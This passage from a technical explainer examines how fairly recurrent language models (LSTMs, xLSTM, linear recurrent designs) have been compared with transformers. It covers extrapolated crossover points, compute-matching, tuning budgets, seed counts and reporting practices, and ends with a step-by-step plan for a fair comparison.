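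The claim about 2 exaFLOPs may come from the straight lines they fitted to the scores. The slopes and intercepts printed in the paper put the crossing at about 4 exaFLOPs, but because of rounding, it could be anywhere from just under 2 to over 10. The quasi-LSTM's largest run stopped at 2.42 exaFLOPs and was still behind.

The results also contradict the claim that the quasi-LSTM needs fewer tokens to reach a similar perplexity. The small quasi-LSTM scored 2.215 after 3.85 billion tokens, and the small GPT had already reached 2.197 after 2.4 billion.

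Holding hours equal also has a drawback, because training speed depends on the code as well as the architecture. The small quasi-LSTM processed 4,494 tokens per second with a simple loop, 11,143 with blocks of 16 tokens and 8,638 with blocks of 32. A parallel scan might have been faster still, but PyTorch, the software library used, didn't offer one. The GPT could also have been faster, but it ran without FlashAttention, a much faster way to compute attention, because FlashAttention made training unstable on the RTX 3090.

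The result of an equal-hours comparison also depends on the hardware. The small GPT is 5.0 times as fast as the small quasi-LSTM on the RTX 3090 and 5.8 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre processor. If each model had been given the same number of A100 hours, the GPT's lead would probably have been slightly larger.

### Predicting a crossing from five points

The quasi-LSTM's perplexity fell faster than the GPT's as the time budget grew. Stanić and colleagues extrapolated both trends and predicted that the quasi-LSTM would catch up at roughly 50,000 hours. Their fitted lines, with $h$ in hours, are

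$$s_{\text{GPT}}=2.406-0.082\ln h,\qquad s_{\text{qLSTM}}=2.722-0.112\ln h$$

The lines meet where $\ln h=0.316/0.030$, at about 37,500 hours. Rounding the slopes to three decimals is enough to move the crossing anywhere from about 26,000 to 56,000 hours, so the figure of 50,000 is consistent with them. Fifty thousand hours is more than 500 times the largest budget tested, and nearly six years of continuous running on one RTX 3090.

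A bigger problem is the choice of curve. A straight line against $\ln h$ has no lower limit. The quasi-LSTM's line reaches a perplexity of 1, which would mean predicting every byte with certainty, after about 4.8 million hours. Other simple curves also follow the five points reasonably well but give completely different crossings:

| Curve fitted to the same five scores per model | Predicted crossing |
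|---|---|
| Straight line in perplexity against $\ln h$ | about 28,000 hours |
| Power law in perplexity | about 560,000 hours |
| Power law in loss | about 44 billion hours |

The GPT's lead also shrank more slowly towards the end. From 12 hours on, successive doublings of the budget reduced it by 0.051, 0.022 and 0.010. If the reductions kept halving, the lead would never fall much below 0.17.

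Longer runs also warrant larger models, and the quasi-LSTM's speed disadvantage grows with size. On the RTX 3090, the GPT was 2.5 times as fast for the smallest models, 5.0 times for the small ones and 7.0 times for the large ones. The experiments provide good evidence that the GPT leads at budgets of up to 96 hours, but very little evidence about which model would lead at 50,000 hours.

### How much more computation an LSTM needs

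We can also express the gap between two models as how much more computation the weaker one needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs and transformers this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as part of a study of where a decade of efficiency gains in language modeling came from.

They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, using 40 training tokens per parameter from C4, a large collection of web text. Both families used the same tokenizer and 128-token sequences, but each family had its own learning rates. At each of 11 model widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs and fitted a parabola to estimate the best one. They then fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with model size.

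To reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81), it needed 29 times as many. Extrapolating to the budgets of the largest models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. In an earlier version of the paper, the first two factors were 6.3 and 26. Reading the first factor directly from the training curves gives 5.9.

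The factor grows because the two loss curves have different slopes. The fitted curves are

$$L_{\text{transformer}}=1.9+86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose an LSTM trained with $C$ operations has the same loss as a transformer trained with $C/f$. Setting the two losses equal gives

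$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore nearly doubles the factor. A 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the transformer's newer components don't explain the difference in slope.

Gundlach and colleagues took their LSTM settings mostly from the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues, but turned off dropout because the models saw fresh text throughout. With the learning rate tuned in both cases, a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the old dropout rates and 5.9 without dropout. The fitted curve implies that closing a gap of that size takes roughly eight times the computation. Keeping the old dropout settings could therefore have doubled the LSTM's apparent disadvantage on a logarithmic scale.

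Some of the remaining choices probably hurt the LSTM. Its gradient stopped after 32 tokens, although the sequences were 128 tokens long. It also had a single layer, so it could grow only in width. The tokenizer had 50,257 tokens, so at the largest width, 384, word vectors took up 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters and left about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had a width of 256, and its 16 layers had about 16 million parameters in total. The LSTM's slope could be flatter partly because nearly all of its added parameters went to word vectors.

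Gundlach and colleagues also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than their one-layer LSTM at every size. That supports their choice of one layer over two at these sizes, but a deeper LSTM might still scale better if it had good connections between its layers, as the four-layer LSTMs of 2017 did.

Other choices probably hurt the transformer. Sequences of 128 tokens give it little chance to use distant text, which is one of its main strengths. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that transformers improve faster than LSTMs with model size because they exploit long contexts. Counting operations ignores the slowness of the LSTM's sequential steps, so matching training hours instead would probably have increased the LSTM's deficit.

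A factor of about 8 for this LSTM at these small sizes therefore seems credible. The factor of 29 is less certain because it extrapolates beyond the data. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs close to $10^{18}$ operations to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM run used only about $10^{17}$ by the usual formula. The factor of 77 requires extrapolating even further. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive such extrapolations are by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023, which includes other innovations, was 3,360-fold, with a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

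### Whether later LSTMs change the answer

Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM variants developed after 2018, including the Mogrifier. This is reasonable because they wanted to know what researchers gained by switching from the LSTMs of that time, but it limits how far the result applies to recurrent models in general.

*ParaRNN* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that LSTM-like models must fall further behind. It describes a way to train nonlinear recurrent models in parallel, and compares modified versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler gated design, with a transformer and with Mamba2, a linear recurrent model. The models have about 400 million to 7 billion parameters. At each size, every architecture trained on the same number of tokens, ranging from 10.5 to 138 billion across sizes. Mamba2 had the lowest perplexity, and the modified LSTM and GRU often beat the transformer. The relative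 gaps stayed about the same as the models grew, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' curves would have predicted a widening lead for the transformer.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ. *ParaRNN* used much larger models, modified recurrent cells and a different way of matching budgets. Still, its results suggest that the factors of 29 and 77 are specific to a particular one-layer LSTM and the way it was enlarged, and do not apply to all gated recurrent models.

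### Where xLSTM beats the transformer

The largest of these comparisons favours the recurrent side. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 Llama 2-style transformers and 380 xLSTMs. The xLSTM descends from the LSTM, and the version used here is a linear recurrent model that stores its memory in a matrix. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with budgets from $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations.

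A comparison of xLSTM and transformer models used two experimental designs. The first fixed each model's size and varied the training length from 22 to as many as 2,200 tokens per parameter. The second fixed the number of operations at one of five levels between $6\times10^{18}$ and $6\times10^{20}$, and traded model size against training length to find the best combination. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same number of operations throughout.

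The formula $C\approx6ND$ assigns the same number of operations per token to a transformer and an xLSTM of the same size, so Beck and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the model separately. By their formulas, a transformer with 406 million parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens needs about 410 million operations per token on the forward pass to compare queries with keys and average the values. An xLSTM of the same size needs about 15 million to update and read its memory. The rest of each model needs about 710 million. The xLSTM can therefore process about 54% more text with the same number of operations.

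The xLSTM's advantage also grows with the context length. For models with 1 billion parameters, the transformer's best training run took 1.8 times as many operations as the xLSTM's at 2,048 tokens of context, 1.9 times as many at 8,192 and 2.6 times as many at 16,384. Anyone who compares the two architectures by operations therefore affects the size of the xLSTM's advantage by choosing the context length.

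The xLSTM's lead at a fixed number of operations mostly disappears when the models have the same number of parameters. A transformer and an xLSTM of the same size had about the same loss when each trained for its own best number of tokens. The xLSTM's lead comes largely from its memory taking fewer operations, which allows a larger model within the same budget.

The xLSTM's lead also shrinks slowly as budgets grow. The table shows the estimated number of operations in the best training run for each model size, at a context of 8,192 tokens.

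| Parameters | Transformer | xLSTM | Transformer relative to xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $3.2\times10^{18}$ | $1.3\times10^{18}$ | 2.4 times |
| 1 billion | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | $9.0\times10^{19}$ | 2.0 times |
| 8 billion | $6.6\times10^{21}$ | $4.0\times10^{21}$ | 1.7 times |
| 67 billion | $2.7\times10^{23}$ | $2.0\times10^{23}$ | 1.4 times |
| 175 billion | $1.4\times10^{24}$ | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | 1.3 times |

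The last three rows are extrapolations, because the largest budget used in these fits was $6\times10^{20}$ operations. The fitted curves also show loss falling slightly faster with compute for the transformer than for the xLSTM. At 22 tokens per parameter, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.050}$ for the transformer and $C^{-0.047}$ for the xLSTM, and the transformer's curve is also steeper at 44, 110, 220 and 550. (These exponents aren't comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who subtracted the unavoidable loss first.) If the trend in the table continued, the two architectures would be level at around $10^{26}$ operations, but that prediction is no more reliable than the one about 50,000 hours.

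The tuning may have favoured the xLSTM. Beck and several colleagues had developed it, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. The recipe sets the optimizer's momentum parameter to 0.99, while Gundlach and colleagues used the more usual 0.9 for their transformers. Beck and colleagues tuned learning rates for selected sizes, but for the four largest sizes in the first design they list seven learning rates for the xLSTM and four for the transformer.

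This could matter because the lead in loss is small. At a slope of 0.05, doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3.4%, or roughly 0.09 at a loss of 2.8. Cerruti and colleagues lowered a transformer's loss by 0.064 by changing only the optimizer. A recipe chosen for the transformer could plausibly remove much of a twofold advantage, though it would have to help at every size to reverse the ranking. The paper also compares training operations, not hours, so it doesn't show which architecture a laboratory could train faster.

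### Why one budget can't settle the ranking

When two loss curves have different slopes, the size of the gap depends on where someone measures it, and so can its direction. If the losses above the unavoidable minimum are $A_1C^{-\alpha_1}$ and $A_2C^{-\alpha_2}$, the curves cross at

$$C^*=\left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)}$$

Gundlach and colleagues' two fits cross at about $9\times10^{12}$ operations, and the LSTM is ahead below that budget. This result is not a reliable prediction, since the fits start at $10^{16}$, but it shows how a pair of curves can favour either architecture. The crossing is also very hard to locate, because the exponent in its formula is one divided by a small difference. Changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.065 or 0.069, with everything else fixed, moves the crossing by a factor of roughly ten.

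Tuning errors can also create a false slope. If a recipe suits small models of one architecture but not large ones, that architecture's curve will flatten, and extrapolating from it will exaggerate the error. Beck and colleagues found a milder version of this when they increased batch size with model size. The larger models' losses shifted relative to the smaller models', so the team switched to one batch size for all models with the same budget.

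Comparing models at several budgets is therefore much more informative than comparing them at one, and a ranking that holds across all of them is fairly reliable within that range. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits such curves for transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids of the two, with 60 to 760 million parameters. The hybrids needed less data and less computation than the transformers across scales. However, all the models used the same optimizer settings, so some of the differences could come from how well those settings suit each design.

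Even a full curve over operations can miss the effect of training length, because the same number of operations can train a large model briefly or a small model for longer. In *Complex KDA* (2026), recurrent and hybrid models lost some of their advantage over the transformer when small models were trained far beyond the most compute-efficient length. The fitted exponents didn't clearly show this loss. Developers often train small models this long because they need less computation to run afterwards, so the ranking at the most compute-efficient length may not be the one they need.

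### Repeated text and fresh text

The scarce resource also differs between the old benchmarks and modern training runs. Gundlach and colleagues reproduce a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to transformers trained on fresh text:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, about the size of WikiText-103, the parameter term adds 0.77 to the loss and the data term adds 2.36. Making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.42, while training on ten times more text would lower it by 1.12. On a fixed benchmark, researchers can only repeat the text they have.

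Training on a small dataset with no time limit favors a model that learns more from each token but runs slowly. Suppose a recurrent model needs half as many tokens as a transformer to reach the same loss but processes them five times more slowly. It would probably reach a lower loss than the transformer on the small dataset. If both models instead trained on web text for a fixed number of hours, the transformer would process five times as many tokens, more than enough to make up for needing twice as many.

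Dropout can also make the results differ, because the rates that suit an LSTM on Penn Treebank hurt it on fresh text. A comparison that uses the same dropout rates in both settings will therefore handicap the LSTM in one of them.

Two results that appear to conflict can both be right because they hold different budgets equal. With parameters matched, a well-tuned LSTM almost equaled Transformer-XL on Penn Treebank, a small dataset that is repeated many times in training. When the comparison instead matched operations, on fresh web text that never ran out, an LSTM needed about eight times a transformer's computation.

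Stanić and colleagues measured a speed of 1,464 tokens per second for their plain LSTM. At that speed, 964 passes through Penn Treebank would take about a week, which is slow but feasible. A single pass through the 15 billion tokens that Cerruti and colleagues used would take about four months, while the small GPT would finish the same pass in just over three days.

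## How to run or judge a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to control all of these distortions at once. The order of the steps matters because later ones depend on earlier choices.

1. State the claim and the budget it concerns before training anything. No experiment can test whether recurrent models are better than transformers. An experiment can test whether one recurrent design has a lower perplexity on WikiText-103 than a transformer when each trains for six hours on the same processor.
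2. Fix the data, the tokenisation and the scoring rule, including whether models may adapt to the test text and how much context each prediction gets. Use the validation text for every choice, and score the test text once.
3. Retrain the baseline in the same code. Matching parameter counts may not be enough. By default, the recurrent state of Mamba2 holds twice as many numbers per block as that of gated linear attention, so Allen-Zhu gave all the recurrent models states of equal size.
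4. Check the retrained baseline against the best public result. Allen-Zhu's transformer passed this check by beating Nvidia's. The 2021 LSTM that scored 45.7 on WikiText-103, three years after another team's 36.4, would have failed it.
5. Tune each model over ranges wide enough that the best value is not at an edge. If it is at an edge, extend the range and keep searching.
6. Give every run a complete learning-rate schedule, including the runs in the search.
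7. Train the chosen settings again with several new seeds. Leave out the run that won the search, because it was probably lucky.
8. Repeat the comparison at several budgets, and tune again at each one.
9. Publish every trial, including the failures, so that readers can draw the expected-best curves and check the edges of the ranges themselves.

### A plan for 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-hours to compare a recurrent model with a transformer, and its claim concerns six-hour training runs. It could divide the time like this:

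| Stage | Runs per model | Hours per run | Hours for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 60 | 1.5 | 180 |
| Search at full length | 20 | 6 | 240 |
| Final runs with new seeds | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| Half budget: search and final runs | 20 + 5 | 3 | 150 |
| Double budget: search and final runs | 10 + 5 | 12 | 360 |

That adds up to 990 hours, about four-fifths of it for searching. The team should use the broad search only to narrow each model's ranges. After 1.5 hours, it is too early to compare the two models, since they may learn at different speeds, or to settle the dropout rates, since the best rates depend on training length.

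Narrowing the ranges first makes the 20 full-length trials much more likely to find a good combination of settings. If four settings matter and a fifth of each range is good, 20 random trials have a 3% chance of including one where all four are good. If the broad search narrows the ranges until half of each one is good, the chance rises to 72%.

### How many seeds

If reruns of one model have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each model gets $n$ seeds, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

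$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Melis and colleagues measured noise of about 0.4 perplexity between reruns on Penn Treebank. If that is the standard deviation, the difference between two models' mean perplexities, with five seeds each, has a standard error of $0.4\times\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.25.

The averages must differ by at least about 2.31 standard errors, or 0.58 perplexity, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the true gap is 0.58, the team will miss it about half the time. The true gap must be about 0.81 for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

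| Seeds per model | Standard error | Observed gap needed | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

In the plan above, going from five seeds to ten at the main budget would take another 60 hours. That seems worthwhile if the team expects a gap of about half a point. With only one run of each model, two equally good models would differ by more than 0.5 about 38% of the time, and by more than 1.0 about 8% of the time.

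A small observed gap doesn't show that two models are equal. If their five-run averages differ by 0.2, the 95% interval for the true gap is about −0.4 to 0.8. Allen-Zhu argues that when two scores are close, the experiment often can't distinguish the models. In earlier runs from Allen-Zhu's project, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, the benefit appeared in every matched comparison.

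When repeating runs with different random seeds would take too much compute, consistent results across settings can partly substitute. Allen-Zhu trained transformers with and without Canon layers at two learning rates in each of four combinations of model size and training length. The version with Canon layers had the higher benchmark average in all eight pairs. If the layers made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 256.

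Rerunning the chosen settings with more seeds also doesn't measure luck in the search. It only measures the score of those settings more precisely, and a different set of random trials might have found better settings for either model. A team that used random search can check for this without more training runs by splitting each model's trials into two halves and seeing whether the same model has the best run in both.

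### What equal tuning means

Researchers can give both models the same number of tuning trials, give both the same computing time, or tune each until it stops improving. These methods can lead to very different searches when one model is slower.

Suppose a full run takes 12 hours for a recurrent model and 4 hours for a transformer, and each gets 240 hours of search. The recurrent model then gets 20 trials and the transformer gets 60. In the earlier example with equally good models and normally distributed scores, this difference in trials alone gave the transformer a false lead of 0.014 bpc. Giving both models 60 trials would avoid the false lead but take 720 hours for the recurrent model and 240 for the transformer.

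The right tuning budget depends on the claim being tested. Someone with a fixed amount of hardware who wants to know which model to adopt should compare them at equal computing time, because slow tuning is a disadvantage of the slower model. To find out which architecture can predict text better, researchers should tune each until it stops improving, as Melis and colleagues tried to do with their 1,500 trials. Giving each model the same number of trials doesn't exactly answer either question, but it is easy to report and much better than tuning only one model.

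Card and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier and found that the best one depended on the computing time available. They calculated computing time by multiplying the number of trials by the average training time. With less than two hours, the simplest representation, fixed word vectors, was best. Between about six hours and a day, adding the outputs of a pretrained language model with frozen weights was better. With ten days, it was better to train the language model's weights too.

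A team that tunes a model until it stops improving needs a stopping rule, such as ending the search when doubling the number of trials lowers the expected best validation perplexity by less than 0.1. A search can also stall because its ranges exclude the good settings, so before stopping, the team should check whether the best settings found lie at the edge of those ranges.

None of these rules removes the advantage that transformers get from earlier research. Mak and Flanigan (2025) point out in *Residual Matrix Transformers* that the usual transformer settings come from years of tuning by the whole field. They describe a "parameterization lottery", in which a new architecture can look good or bad depending on how well existing settings happen to suit it.

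Anyone who adopts a transformer today gets its well-tested defaults, so a practical comparison can reasonably include them. But if the question is what each architecture could achieve with equal effort, the defaults bias the comparison.

To reduce this bias, Mak and Flanigan ran 100 random trials each for a standard transformer and their new model, a transformer that passes information between layers in a matrix instead of a vector. The trials varied the learning rate, the spread of the starting weights and three multipliers inside the network. The new model then reached the transformer's final loss with 58% fewer operations, though it took 4% more time.

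The paper gives a search range of 0.1 to 1 for each multiplier, but the tuned transformer's listed values include 9.76 and 5.52. If the real upper limit was 10, then 9.76 was almost at the edge, and the transformer might have improved with a wider range. The paper doesn't list the new model's chosen settings, so readers can't check them.

Mak and Flanigan also compared their model with three other modified transformers. For this comparison, they gave every model standard transformer settings because tuning them all would have taken too much compute. Two of the three did worse than the ordinary transformer, with training losses of 3.47 and 3.54 against 3.43. Either modification might still be useful with settings tuned for it.

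### Tuning small models and transferring the settings

Training a large model dozens of times takes too much compute, so researchers often tune a small model and reuse its settings for the large one. Mak and Flanigan's trials each processed about 20 million tokens, while their largest final runs processed 6 billion.

Copying a learning rate from a small model to a large one usually fails. Each output of a wider layer sums more terms, so changing every weight by the same amount moves the output further. The best learning rate therefore falls as the model gets wider. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, corrects for this by scaling the starting weights and the learning rate with the width. One common version divides a base rate by the width to get the learning rate of the hidden layers. A base rate of 1.0 then gives a learning rate of 0.0039 at width 256 and 0.00098 at width 1,024.

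Researchers first derived and tested μP for other networks, including transformers, and later theory suggested that Mamba-like models need different rules. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, tested whether the original rules work anyway. They trained transformers, pure Mamba models and several mixtures, and looked for the best learning rate at each width:

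| Model | Scaling | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | standard | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Mamba | standard | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Alternating Mamba and transformer layers | standard | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| All three | μP (base rate) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With standard scaling, someone who tuned both pure models at width 256 and copied the learning rates to width 1,024 would train the transformer at ten times its best rate and Mamba at about three times its best rate, giving Mamba an unfair advantage. However, 0.003 was the lowest rate tested for Mamba with standard scaling, so its best rate may be lower. Testing lower rates would show whether it is.

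In a test of seven architectures on web text, reusing a small model's learning rate with standard scaling raised the larger model's loss by 1.1% to 8.7%. At a loss of 3, even a 1.1% increase is 0.033, which is as large as many of the gaps between architectures. With the original μP rules, the best base rate stayed the same for all seven architectures, so reusing it did not raise the loss. However, neighbouring rates in the main search differed by a factor of about three, so a small shift in the best rate could have gone unnoticed.

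The rules seem to work because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so recurrent and attention layers get updates of similar size even when their gradients differ greatly. In tests by Seo and colleagues, Muon did not transfer when scaled as its developers recommend, so a team that uses it may need to tune again at the larger size.

*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) provides similar evidence for another linear recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet. It derives μP-style rules for the model and reports that the learning rate transferred with both AdamW and plain gradient descent, while standard scaling failed. With plain gradient descent, the gates needed different scaling from the usual μP rules.

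This is good evidence that learning rates can transfer for several linear recurrent models trained on fresh text. It is much weaker evidence about the older benchmarks, because neither study tested an LSTM and a method for transferring learning rates doesn't also transfer dropout rates, which depend on the model's size relative to its data.

Repeated text can also make the training loss a poor guide for tuning. In 2,000 steps on WikiText-2, the models of Seo and colleagues were trained on the text about seven times. The best base rate was 1.0 according to the training loss but 0.1 according to the validation loss. Someone tuning on a small benchmark should use the validation loss and tune the regularization again at the final size.

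### What papers report

Card and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting experiments. For every result, it asks for the hardware, the average running time, the data splits, the validation score behind each test score and a link to the code. For every hyperparameter search, it asks for the range of each setting, the best settings found, the number of trials, and how the researchers chose which values to try and which settings were best. It also asks for either the expected best validation score or another summary of how scores varied across the search.

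None of the 50 papers in their 2018 sample reported every item.

| Item | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Data splits | 92% |
| Best settings, at least in part | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation score | 24% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

A reader of most of these papers could repeat the final run but couldn't tell whether the baseline had received a comparable search.

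These percentages are old, and reporting may have improved. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required a similar checklist with every submission in 2019. Some recent architecture studies also publish far more detail. Allen-Zhu released the recipes, scores and training curves of all 64 final runs, and Cerruti and colleagues released the scripts that launched their runs.

Researchers comparing recurrent models and transformers should report a few items that the checklist omits: the number of training tokens and epochs, the length of the gradient window, the number of seeds, and whether the recurrent state carries over between stretches of test text. They should also report which scores they copied from other papers.

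### Reading a paper that did only part of this

Few papers will follow the whole procedure, but readers can still learn from the others by checking which model each shortcut helped. If it helped the losing model, the result is stronger than it looks. Allen-Zhu's linear recurrent models took two to three times as many optimizer steps as the transformers on the same number of tokens, and at the two smaller sizes they were also tried with an extra learning rate. The recurrent models still did worse at retrieving facts from their input, so these advantages can't explain that result.

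The 350-million-parameter comparison by Cerruti and colleagues is a good example for a reader to annotate. They used single runs and short learning-rate tests. They kept the data, tokeniser, context length and batch size the same for every design, but they also used the same weight decay throughout.

A reader can judge the gaps in loss by comparing them with rough estimates of noise and tuning error. In the paper's shorter experiments, a few results that look like repeats of the same run differ in loss by 0.001 to 0.008. Tuning errors are probably larger. In the 1.3-billion-parameter runs, changing the learning rate moved DeltaNet's loss by 0.022 in the pure stack and 0.043 in the hybrid. Gaps much above 0.04 are therefore fairly safe to trust, but smaller ones could come from the training settings.

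| Claim | Gap with AdamW | Gap with Muon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Kimi Delta Attention beats the transformer | 0.066 | 0.059 | Probably survives |
| Pure DeltaNet beats the transformer | 0.031 | 0.015 | Undecided |
| The transformer beats pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.020 | 0.048 | Undecided |
| Adding attention improves both Gated DeltaNet designs | 0.073 to 0.077 | 0.070 to 0.076 | Probably survives |
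| Adding attention improves DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention | 0.019 to 0.034 | 0.017 to 0.035 | Undecided |

Adding attention lowered the loss in all eight pairs, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. But the learning rates were tuned only in short runs of the hybrids, so they could have suited the hybrids better than the pure stacks in every pair.

The verdicts are also based on training all models on the same number of tokens. The paper's measured training speeds allow a rough estimate for equal training hours. With Muon, the transformer's loss fell by about 0.10 per doubling of training text between 1 and 15 billion tokens. The transformer trained 16% faster than pure Kimi Delta Attention, so equal hours would shrink the recurrent model's lead from 0.059 to about 0.04. Pure Gated DeltaNet trained 19% faster than the transformer, so its deficit would shrink from 0.048 to about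 0.02. With AdamW, the same calculation removes Gated DeltaNet's deficit.

The speed measurements are more reliable because they don't depend on tuning. With sequences of 32,000 tokens, one training step took 3.37 seconds for the transformer and 0.96 seconds for pure Gated DeltaNet. The size of that advantage is specific to this code and hardware, so another laboratory would have to measure its own.

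With both optimizers, two of the four pure recurrent designs had a lower loss than the transformer and two had a higher one, so the results do not support a general claim that linear recurrent models beat transformers at this size. Testing only Kimi Delta Attention would have shown a clear win for recurrence, while testing only Gated DeltaNet-2 would have favored the transformer.
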